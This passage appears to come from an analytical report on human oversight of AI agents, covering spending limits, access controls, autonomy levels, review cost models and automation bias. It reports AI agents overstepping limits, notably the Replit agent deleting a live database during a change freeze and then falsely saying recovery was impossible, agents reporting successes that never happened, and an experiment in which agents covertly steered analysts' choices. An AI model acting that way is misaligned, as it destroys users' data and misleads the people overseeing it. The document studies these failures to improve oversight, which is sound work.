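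EDS ⊆ D′ ⊆ D

and every action the agent could take falls into one of three groups. If the action is in EDS, the agent goes ahead. If it is in D′ but not in EDS, a person has to decide. If it is outside D′, the agent may not do it even with someone's approval.

Take an online shop with an agent that handles refunds. The agent may refund up to $100 by itself. A larger refund, up to the price the customer paid, needs an employee's consent. Sending the money to a card other than the one that paid is outside D′, so an employee who clicks "approve" on such a request changes nothing. Dayos divides its IT requests in much the same way. Besides the 60 per cent that its agent handles alone, there are 30 per cent for which the agent diagnoses the fault but an engineer must approve the repair, and 10 per cent that the agent never touches. (How to sort decisions into such groups is a separate problem.)

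Having two filters lets the shop react quickly to suspected fraud. It can shrink EDS to refunds under $20, or to nothing, without rewriting its refund policy. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a scheme that makes it easier to reduce an agent's authority than to increase it. A violation can trigger an immediate downgrade or suspension. An agent with a good record does not gain authority automatically, because an upgrade requires documented human approval, a time limit and later recertification. They offer the scheme for testing and do not claim that it has worked in a real bank.

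### A limit on each refund and a limit on the day

The shop's $100 limit applies to each refund separately. A single refund of $150 would need an employee's approval, but the agent could pay 300 refunds of $90 in a day without it. Each would be in EDS, and together they would cost the shop $27,000.

The shop can add a daily cap of $2,000. If S is the total that the agent has already refunded that day, a new refund of x dollars is in EDS only if

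x ≤ 100 and S + x ≤ 2,000.

The agent can pay 22 refunds of $90 each, which come to $1,980. The 23rd would bring the total to $2,070, so it goes to an employee. Whether a refund is in EDS now depends on both the refund and what the agent did earlier in the day, so something has to track the day's total.

The $2,000 cap applies to good and bad refunds alike. If a faulty batch of kettles leads to 300 honest claims for $90 each, 278 customers will have to wait for an employee. In setting the cap, the shop therefore has to weigh how much it would risk losing before somebody looks against how many customers it is willing to keep waiting. The employee who sees the 23rd claim could recognise the pattern and raise the cap for that product for one day.

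An agent could still pay a $250 claim as two refunds of $90 and one of $70, satisfying both limits without involving the employee, so the shop also needs a limit on total refunds per order. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own cap, they could pay out $20,000 in total.

One of IMDA's case studies has both kinds of limit. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, what it may accept as an expense claim and the maximum for the whole bank transfer. The maximum is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, then blocks and records anything outside it. The agent therefore cannot exceed this maximum even if it misjudges several claims.

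### Limits in software and limits in a prompt

The shop can impose its $100 limit in two ways. It can write "never refund more than $100" in the agent's prompt, the text instructions that the model reads before it starts work. Or it can programme the payment system to reject any larger refund from the agent. The second method is an access control, and it works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

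IMDA advises organisations to use access controls where they can, especially for risky actions. In its guidance on OpenClaw, it warns that agents may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in a prompt. Users also word these limits differently. The Meta researcher had told her agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and to take no action until she said so, but according to Huang the agent's memory system dropped that instruction. If she had given the agent permission only to read her mail, it could not have archived or deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

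Some limits are too vague for an access control to enforce. A payment system can check a payment against a maximum amount, but no simple rule will detect every insulting reply to a customer. IMDA accepts that another AI model may be the best check for such varied problems, and recommends extra monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

Sohail and Haider tested software limits they had built for a business application. Their system shows the model only the actions that the current user is entitled to take. When the model proposes one, the system checks that the inputs are complete and valid. It asks the user to choose if a name matches several records, and it pauses for confirmation before sensitive steps. The application itself then carries out the action, so the model never has direct access to the database. The researchers ran 25 trials covering seven kinds of failure,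 such as unauthorised actions and malformed requests. With all the limits in place, the AI system completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With some of the limits switched off, it completed only 17.

The AI system achieved more with more restrictions. Sohail and Haider explain that the checks returned specific error messages, which helped the model correct its requests. Without the checks, the model retried after generic errors or reported successes that had not happened. This explanation is plausible, since "the order number is missing" is more useful to a model than "request failed".

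The trial was small, and the researchers were testing their own system. A system that acted unsafely in one run out of ten would still complete 25 runs safely about 7 per cent of the time. Sohail and Haider reply that some of their protections, such as hiding actions the user has no right to take, work by construction and do not depend on the sample. The trial also did not compare software limits with limits in a prompt, because the researchers switched protections off instead of rewriting them as instructions. The case for access controls therefore rests mainly on how they work and on incidents where instructions failed.

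The trial showed that access controls can miss a change that the user is permitted to make but did not intend. With the limits off, the AI system twice changed the wrong record. The application's own security checks allowed both changes because the user had permission to make them and the requests were valid in form. Only asking the user before each change could have caught the mistakes.

### The deleted database

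The best-known case of an AI agent breaking a limit set in its prompt happened in 2025, when an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's live database. The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Ghanem uses the case as an example of a vendor answering for its agent.

SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* recounts first-hand how Replit's agent, after nine days of work, deleted a database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent did this during a freeze on changes and after eleven warnings in capital letters. It ran the destructive commands after some of its database queries returned nothing, then wrongly said that recovery was impossible. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a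 catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin restored the data himself. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the application was a demonstration but the deleted data was real.

Huang describes the case as permitted steps adding up to an outcome nobody authorised. In this reading, Lemkin approved a task, the agent carried out many operations that each looked plausible, and nothing checked where they were leading. The shop's refunds show that this can happen. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list it among the failures banks should expect, describing it as valid permissions that combine into an unauthorised chain of actions.

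SaaStr's account supports only part of Huang's reading. The platform did allow every command, in that no software stopped any of them. But Lemkin had explicitly forbidden all changes, so the agent exceeded its authority with the first change it made during the freeze. It did not take a long sequence of commands to produce an unauthorised result. The platform did not enforce Lemkin's limit. According to SaaStr, a real freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture", and the agent had direct access to the live data because the platform used a single database for development and customers.

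Another of Huang's examples is closer to his point. Engineers at Amazon were allowed to use an AI coding tool, and the tool decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. Huang says nobody had authorised it to make that decision, and he mentions no instruction against it. But the harm came more from one bad decision than from many harmless ones adding up, so the refunds illustrate his point more clearly.

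Replit's remedies, which included the separate databases and the planning mode, moved some of the limits into software. By default, the agent now works only on the development side. According to Replit's documentation, the two kinds of database have run on different infrastructure since December 2025. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. A user is safe while she stays in that mode, but once she lets the agent write code again, the software doesn't enforce a request to leave part of the program alone.

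### Work that nobody can specify in advance

A refund is an easy case because the shop knows what refunds involve. Setting limits is harder when a manager asks an agent to find out why sales fell last month and fix the problem. She cannot list the files it will need or the changes it may have to make, because working those out is part of the task. Wide limits will offer little protection, but narrow ones may stop the agent every few minutes. Huang writes that if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the instruction "has not defined a task—it has granted a license". IMDA also acknowledges a gap, because permission systems usually have fixed scopes, while agents in complex situations need permissions that change with the context and the level of risk.

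Defenders of bounded automation can answer that limits only need to state what the agent may do without asking. A person then decides about everything else, including actions that nobody anticipated. IMDA recommends this kind of default, in which the system refuses an action if no approval policy exists for it or if the supervisor is unreachable.

The sales agent could begin with permission to read sales figures and website logs. If it finds that the payment page fails on certain phones, it can ask to edit a test copy of the page, and the manager can grant that for the afternoon. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy already works similarly, according to IMDA. It reads files freely but needs approval to edit them, and the approval expires when the session ends. A command that the user has approved before can require fresh approval if a later version looks suspicious.

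How well this works depends on what triggers the question. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which is a pause at a fixed step whatever the agent has produced, from escalation, in which the agent itself decides to stop because, for example, its confidence is low or its instructions conflict. This kind of escalation is useful for problems that no designer foresaw, but it cannot serve as the limit, because an agent that is confident but wrong will not stop. In the scheme of de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, the trigger is an attempt to act outside EDS, which separate software can detect however confident the agent is. A deployer can use both, as long as the agent's own requests for help are an addition to the enforced boundary. Safin and Balta also warn that too many vague requests wear down users' trust, and a manager who receives one every few minutes may stop reading them.

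The manager will receive fewer approval requests if the agent can do most of its work on things that are easy to discard. Safin and Balta separate changes that people can easily reverse, such as drafts and pending entries, from final submissions and payments. An agent that can freely change a test copy of the website can try twenty repairs that nobody anticipated, and the manager needs to consider only the one it proposes to release.

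That works less well when the exploring itself affects other people. If the manager had asked the agent to negotiate lower prices with her suppliers, every email would reveal something about her position that she could not take back. The agent could still draft the emails for her to send, but she would then be conducting the negotiation herself.

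## Which decisions should be kept for people?

The online shop's agent pays refunds of up to $100 by itself and passes larger ones to an employee. Nothing so far explains why the limit should be $100 and not $400, or why it should be based on money at all. Sending one customer's records to another involves no payment, but it can do more harm than a large refund.

### Singapore's four tests

IMDA advises organisations to define the points at which an agent needs human approval, and suggests four kinds. The first is high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law. The second is irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment. The third is unusual behaviour, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. The fourth is limits that users may set themselves, because they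 differ in how much risk they accept. If the traveller had told her assistant agent to ask before spending more than €100, she would have seen the €460 price before she paid it.

Software can apply some of these tests more easily than others. Designers can set a numerical spending limit and list the irreversible actions in advance. Unusual behaviour shows up only in comparison with other cases or over a whole run, so detecting it requires ongoing monitoring. For example, if an agent repeats the same paid search 4,000 times, each request may look normal on its own. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore distinguishes checkpoints that designers set beforehand from reviews that begin during a run, when the software coordinating several agents detects odd behaviour or rising costs.

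*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) turns similar tests into a rule. The agent must ask a person if its chance of success is below a set threshold, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds its budget. Any one of these is enough, however trivial the action. Since the guide counts sending emails as irreversible, an agent that emails 2,000 customers a day would need 2,000 approvals, many of them for messages about parcel delivery times.

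The size of that burden depends on the work. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined nearly a million tool calls, meaning single uses of a tool by an agent. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, but Claude itself did the classifying, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that writes to customers would have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

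Dayos, the company that sorts its IT requests into three groups, scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The last question matters because a deployer may want a human check that nobody has time to perform. The deployer then has to either let the agent act alone or keep it away from the task.

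In an account that IMDA published, the Singapore bank OCBC describes how its private banking subsidiary uses AI agents for a high-stakes task, drafting memos on where each client's wealth came from. The agents read clients' tax filings, property documents and company reports. Each agent has a narrow job, such as extracting figures or checking the draft, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. None of them may decide whether to accept a client. People review the agents' reading of the financial documents and validate the final memo.

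The earlier review is useful because a mistake in one step can affect later ones. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little. At the bank, a misread dividend could distort the memo's account of a client's income. OCBC describes the design but gives no figures for how many mistakes the reviewers find. Even when people make the final decision, the agents have some influence over it, since a reviewer who reads only the memo will not see a document that the agents overlooked.

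### Approving an action, a plan or a policy

A company that wants a person's approval also has to choose what that person approves. The traveller could approve one action, the €460 charge. She could approve a plan to find a Sunday seat, give up the Friday one and pay no more than €500. Or she could approve a standing policy that lets the agent make any flight change under €500 from now on.

A person who approves a single action knows exactly what she is agreeing to, but she sees only one step. Ten steps that each look sensible can still produce a result she did not want. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users also sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests when a task takes dozens of actions.

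Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Plan Mode, in which the agent presents its whole plan and the user can edit it before approving. This shows the user where the work is heading, but she approves the plan before anyone knows what the agent will find. If a traveller approves a plan to book a direct Sunday flight, and that flight sells out, her approval doesn't settle whether the agent should book the remaining flight, which includes a night in another city. IMDA lists drifting from an earlier plan among the ways that agents fail, so the deployer also has to say which changes to a plan need fresh approval.

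A policy covers cases that nobody has looked at yet. In Ghanem's "action envelope", an accountable person defines in advance which actions a machine may take at speed, and those actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. A policy saves the most human effort, but it can go out of date or apply to a case its author never imagined.

Tencent's account of its coding agent CodeBuddy, also in IMDA's framework, illustrates the problem. A user's permission to edit files expires when the session ends, but approval of shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) is permanent for a given project or command. In Tencent's example, a developer permanently allows a command that fetches documentation. A later command follows the same pattern but also writes an unexpected file. The permanent approval would let it run if Tencent's monitoring software did not detect the difference.

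CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. For example, before a database backup, it tells the user that the original data will not change. A user who cannot read the command relies on this explanation when she approves it, so her approval protects her only if the explanation is accurate. Tencent lets users loosen the default permissions for prototypes and recommends stricter ones for projects with passwords or live systems. Like OCBC, Tencent reports how its checkpoints work but not how many mistakes they prevent.

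People seem to move from approving individual actions towards approving policies as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a different way of supervising, which is plausible because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But interrupting an agent at its tenth command does not undo the first nine, and the figures don't show whether users stepped in before any harm was done.

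### Ghanem's levels and roles

Ghanem offers a way to choose between these arrangements for each type of action. His framework, written for software security, has five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supplies information at most | Perform the action |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
| L2, approved autonomy | Prepares the action and carries it out once approved | Approve each action |
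| L3, bounded autonomy | Acts within limits that people set in advance | Watch, veto or halt it, and audit a sample |
| L4, full autonomy | Acts | Learn of it afterwards, if at all |

He thinks most disputes about human oversight arise because people don't say whether they mean L2 or L3. The highest level he would allow for an action depends on five things: how much harm a mistake would do, whether and how quickly someone could undo it, whether there is time for a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could manipulate the inputs. He gives reversibility the most weight because it "converts an error into a cost".

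An AI system may rank security alerts at L4 because the ranking changes nothing by itself. It may block a suspicious source of internet traffic at L3 if the block expires automatically. But changes to the code that checks users' passwords stay at L2. The level can also differ within a single activity. A system may attack an isolated copy of a company's software at L3, but it needs a person's approval for each target to attack the live version.

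The framework is inconsistent about urgent actions. Ghanem's rule allows L3 when there is no time for review and the action is either reversible or open to an independent check, but his definition of L3 includes only reversible actions. An urgent action that can be independently checked but not undone therefore meets the rule but not the definition. The definition is the safer guide, given the weight he places on reversibility. He also says elsewhere that a machine should not have the power to take an action that falls outside its envelope and cannot wait for approval. Each organisation decides for itself what counts as "high" or "low", so two companies could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite answers. Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole.

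Ghanem then divides the human side into three roles. An operator performs or approves individual actions. Like Howarth, Ghanem does not count an operator as oversight if she lacks the competence, information or time to do the job properly. A supervisor adjusts the limits within the organisation's policy, watches the system and can stop it. An accountable owner decides what the system is for and which actions may reach L3 or L4, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results at every level. The owner must also be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. At the travel company, the employee who approves a €600 charge is an operator, whatever her job title. She becomes a supervisor when she watches the smaller charges on a screen, but neither role makes her the accountable owner.

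People keep some decisions at every level, including changing the system's requirements or limits, retraining or replacing a model, switching off a safeguard and signing off an incident. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) found a similar division in tools for testing and releasing software. The agents it examined write repairs and rerun tests, but none may change an approval gate or a release policy without human approval. The study relied partly on companies' own documentation, which may be incomplete.

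They also warn that this division could disappear gradually. A company might first let an agent write repairs, then let it edit the workflow that tests them, and later let it adjust the threshold for releasing them. Each extension may look reasonable by itself, but together they could leave people without control over what gets released. Whoever approves an extension therefore needs to know about the earlier ones.

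### When a review is worth its cost

Ghanem's criteria don't specify how much harm justifies how much human effort. For ordinary business losses, a company can compare expected costs. Suppose an agent proposes an action that is wrong with probability p, and a wrong action loses the company L. Having a person review the action costs c in wages and delay. The reviewer catches a wrong action with probability d. She refuses a good action with probability f, which loses the company the benefit B.

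The review helps if the action is wrong and she notices. That happens with probability p × d and saves L. The review does damage if the action is good and she refuses it, which happens with probability (1 − p) × f and loses B. The company pays c in every case. So, on average, the review pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B.

Take these invented but plausible values: p = 2 per cent, d = 60 per cent, c = $4, f = 5 per cent and B = $20. The right-hand side is 4 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 20, or about $5. For a $5,000 payment that the company would lose entirely, the left-hand side is 0.02 × 0.6 × 5,000 = $60, so a review is worthwhile. For a $40 refund, the left-hand side is only $0.48, which doesn't justify a review. The two sides are equal when L is about $415, so a shop with these values should set its limit there.

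The answer is sensitive to B, which probably differs between a refund and a large payment. If refusing a legitimate $5,000 payment would make a supplier stop deliveries and cost the shop more than about $1,140, reviewing even a payment that large would do more harm than good.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, use a closely related rule, which they describe as standard in research on when a model should pass a case to a person. They apply it to a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm migrating salmon. Their main scenario treats missing a warm day as 100 times as bad as having an expert review a prediction, and a false alarm as three times as bad as a review. If the expert never errs, a prediction of "safe" should go to the expert whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 per cent, and a prediction of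 "too warm" only when that chance exceeds 33 per cent. A single confidence threshold, like the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, would apply the same limit to both predictions.

They also show that sending a group of cases to a person improves accuracy only if she is right more often than the model on those same cases. In one group, the person had to be right more than about 93 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time would have made the results less accurate. She might still have been useful if she caught the more serious mistakes.

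### Too many requests

The cost rule treats d as fixed, but a reviewer's attention depends on how much else she has to review. Suppose she checks ten $5,000 payments a day and catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The shop considers having her check forty $500 payments as well. At a 60 per cent catch rate, each of these extra reviews saves $6 on average and costs about $5, so all forty are worth doing under the rule. If the extra work lowers her catch rate to 50 per cent, however, each review of a $500 payment saves about as much as it costs, and each review of a $5,000 payment saves $50 instead of $60. The shop then loses $100 a day in protection on the $5,000 payments and gains almost nothing from the extra reviews.

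Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions proposed by coding agents. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests. After that, reliability fell by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the reviewer checked every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. Under the best policy, the reviewer checked 64 per cent of the actions, and 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. These figures follow from an assumption about fatigue, not from measurements of people, but the simulation shows how a company could make itself less safe by asking for more approvals.

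Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that sign-offs and audits developed to suit the pace of human work and can't keep up with what agents produce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. It also suggests planting known mistakes among the requests, which would let the company estimate d for the cost rule.

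### Mistakes that arrive together

The rule also treats each action separately, so it misses the value of a check that could reveal a fault affecting many actions. Under the rule, the shop would never review a $40 refund. Suppose, though, that on any given day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a software update has made the agent pay every refund twice, which would cost $40,000 by the evening. If checking one refund early in the morning would catch this fault 60 per cent of the time, the check is worth about 0.001 × 0.6 × $40,000 = $24, far more than the $5 it costs.

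A second check is worth less because the first has probably found any fault already. If the reviewer's misses are independent, the second check is worth about $9.60 and a third $3.84, so the shop should check two refunds each morning. Dayos similarly has a reviewer audit a cross-section of its automated IT requests. Ghanem expects that auditing a sample will catch more mistakes than case-by-case approval when volumes are high, though he presents this as a hypothesis to test.

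One mistake can also cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model of this that does not use measured values. If mistakes did not spread, a company would review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeded the cost of a review, and otherwise review none. In one example, the expected harm is only 80 per cent of that cost, but the company should still review about 92 per cent of actions because unreviewed mistakes feed into later actions.

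Averaging also obscures very large losses. Under the cost rule, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $1,000. A small shop that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 million has good reason to treat the two differently.

### Rights and sums of money

The hardest cases are those where someone outside the company bears the loss. If hiring software wrongly rejects a good applicant, the employer may lose very little, because another good applicant is usually available. An employer that counted only its own losses would hardly ever review a rejection. It could include the applicant's lost wages in L, but her objection may not be about money.

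X0PA, which sells AI recruitment software, says in IMDA's framework that it keeps people involved in shortlisting and final selection. It warns them that its agents can misinterpret unusual careers. The warning helps an applicant with such a career only if a recruiter reads the applicant's file. A recruiter who shortlists from the top twenty names in the agents' ranking makes the choice herself, but she may never consider the applicant ranked fortieth.

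As a benefits system becomes more accurate, p falls, and so does the expected saving from a review. A sufficiently accurate system would pass the test with no human review. But if the argument from legitimacy is right, the office still has to grant claimants a hearing before it compares any costs.

An official with 500 claimants waiting still has to decide whom to see first, and comparing expected costs can help her. Yu and colleagues show that when reviews are scarce, they should go to the cases with the largest expected saving. She could use the same method to put claimants who are about to lose their homes at the front of the queue, as long as everyone eventually gets a hearing.

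## Does the person at the decision point really decide?

An official who gives every claimant a hearing still has to make up her own mind. If she reads the benefits system's decision, finds it plausible and signs it, the claimant has hardly had a hearing. The cost rule for reviews also depends on her judgement, because a reviewer who signs whatever reaches her catches almost no errors.

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites their work for the observation that people who approve proposals tend to ratify what others have prepared for them. An AI agent that gathers the facts, drafts the options and recommends one prepares nearly everything the approver sees. People also tend to accept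 an automated system's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

### Findings from before AI agents

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt with people who supervised industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge pointed out that, besides losing practice, these operators had to check a computer that was installed because it made decisions better or faster than they could. They could not redo the calculation in time, so they could only judge whether the result looked reasonable. She also cited research showing that even well-motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

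Governments came to rely on human checks anyway. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty software. He argued that agencies should produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

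The broadest evidence from this period is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI system, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI system was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed gains.

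The comparison is demanding, since the combinations did beat people working alone. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, before companies used agents widely. But the pattern is discouraging for human review, because organisations usually automate a decision when they believe the system is at least as good as their staff.

Skill does not reliably protect people either. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. With the tool, the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at spotting difficult cancers. Six is a small sample, but these are the readers a hospital would choose as reviewers. In another study, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as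 it influenced those of undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, but most of the agents denied it.

### An experiment with 50 analysts

In October 2026 Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial of the same problem with AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues quote its finding that, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their agent secretly favoured.

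Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the study's design in full. The researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of data to establish what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an agent. Each analyst had to evaluate a fictional advisory programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it.

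The analysts made four choices of method: how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data. Each choice had two reasonable options. For example, productivity could be measured as the harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. A coin toss determined which option the agent would argue for, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had to argue without distorting the data, and had to give up its position if the evidence went against it.

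In ordinary work, an analyst and an agent may agree because they have both noticed the same thing. Here the coin toss set the agent's preference, so without any influence the two would have agreed about half the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports agreement rates of 92 per cent for the productivity measure, 90 per cent for the weighting, 82 per cent for the method of comparison and 81 per cent for the farms to include.

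Among analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments, 60 per cent switched when it argued for the other option and 6 per cent switched when it agreed with them. Ordinary second thoughts therefore explain little of the switching.

The analysts also tended to present the agent's reasoning as their own. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent used its arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and 15 per cent said where the arguments came from. In the final questionnaire, 52 per cent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who credited it with the leading role.

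The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expansion, 54 per cent of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent favoured something else. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was statistically significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.037) but not in the main one, which adjusted for differences between participants (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided, which makes them easier to pass. The researchers attribute the weaker effect to the analysts having numerical results by then, and a threshold to compare them with. This is only partly reassuring, because the earlier choices of method could have changed those results.

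Following the agent was not a mistake in this trial, because both options were defensible. TecnoAndroid fairly points out that accepting a sound argument does not mean giving up one's independence. But there was an equally sound argument for the other option, and most analysts would probably have accepted it if the coin had landed the other way. If many research teams use the same model, its leanings could tilt all their results in a direction nobody chose.

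The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect and, as UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* notes, tested only one task. Everyday influence may well be weaker. The agents also seem to have been useful. The 50 analysts who had one finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for the 11 who worked alone. Three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of the 11. Those 11 had chosen to work alone and were less experienced on average, so the agents may not have caused the difference.

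TecnoAndroid reports that Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi tested the effect of wrong advice on 3,132 people in five experiments released in July 2026. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI system, far fewer said they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what people achieved without the suggestion, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

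### Approving a coding agent's requests

Outside experiments, the largest body of evidence comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission before running commands or changing files. When Anthropic introduced a mode that uses software to screen these requests, John Hughes reported in *How We Built Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users approve 93 per cent of the requests they see. The figure excludes sessions in which users let the agent run without asking.

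An approval rate of 93 per cent does not by itself show that a user is careless. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. One user reads every request and refuses 70, including all 20 harmful ones. Another refuses 70 without reading any, and stops one or two of the harmful ones by luck. Both have approved 93 per cent, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, and ordinary usage data seldom include that.

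The amount of work behind each decision also varies. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before returning to the user. The longest 0.1 per cent of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A user reviewing 45 minutes of work has to judge many connected changes at once, and may find it easier to check that the program runs than to understand how it works.

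### Measuring a person's share of the outcome

An organisation could use information theory to measure how much its reviewers contribute. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) bases this measure on how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the automation's contribution is known, so if none remains, the person has added nothing.

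Let Y be the automation's recommendation and Z the action that finally happens. The person's share is

R = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A result that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y.

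Take a bank whose system recommends approving half of its loan applications and refusing the other half. A loan officer follows both kinds of recommendation 95 per cent of the time. Half of all applicants still get a loan, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who has seen the recommendation can predict the outcome with 95 per cent confidence, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z|Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.286 bits.

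The officer's share is therefore 0.286 / 1, or about 0.29. If she followed every recommendation, it would be zero.

| How often the officer follows the system | Her share of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 86% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 1 |

She departs from the recommendation in only 5 per cent of cases, but her share is 0.29 because entropy gives a lot of weight to rare outcomes. The share is therefore not the percentage of cases she decides. If the analysts' choices split evenly between the options, their trial corresponds roughly to the row for 86 per cent, and their share would be 0.58. A coin toss had swayed most of those choices, so a share above one half does not prove independence.

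Douer and Meyer used the measure to predict how much a perfectly rational operator would contribute to a weapon system that picks out targets. The operator and the machine observe different properties of an object, and each has a sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other things. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, her contribution falls below 20 per cent. At more than three times, it is close to zero. She always makes the final decision, but her observations are so much poorer than the machine's that it is nearly always sensible to follow its recommendation. Automation bias therefore explains only some of people's deference, and training a reviewer to be more sceptical would sometimes make the results worse.

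The operator's share increases if she and the machine's designers value the outcomes differently. In one case where the machine was three times as sensitive as she was, a large enough difference in values raised her share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. An operator who is much more worried than the designers about hitting civilians has a reason to overrule even an accurate machine. If time plays no part, the model gives the same share to an operator whose consent the machine needs and to one who can only veto its actions. If operators had only a few seconds to react, the two positions would probably differ a great deal.

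The prediction has some support from people who were not perfectly rational. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) ran two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the share participants actually contributed and the share they believed they had contributed. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little, and so contributed more than the model predicted.

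These participants judged their own share fairly well, whereas the estate agents and Anthropic's analysts did not. The tasks may explain the difference. A classification aid gives a verdict that the user can keep separate from her own impression, while an agent that argues its case gives reasons, which she can more easily mistake for her own.

### What the score leaves out

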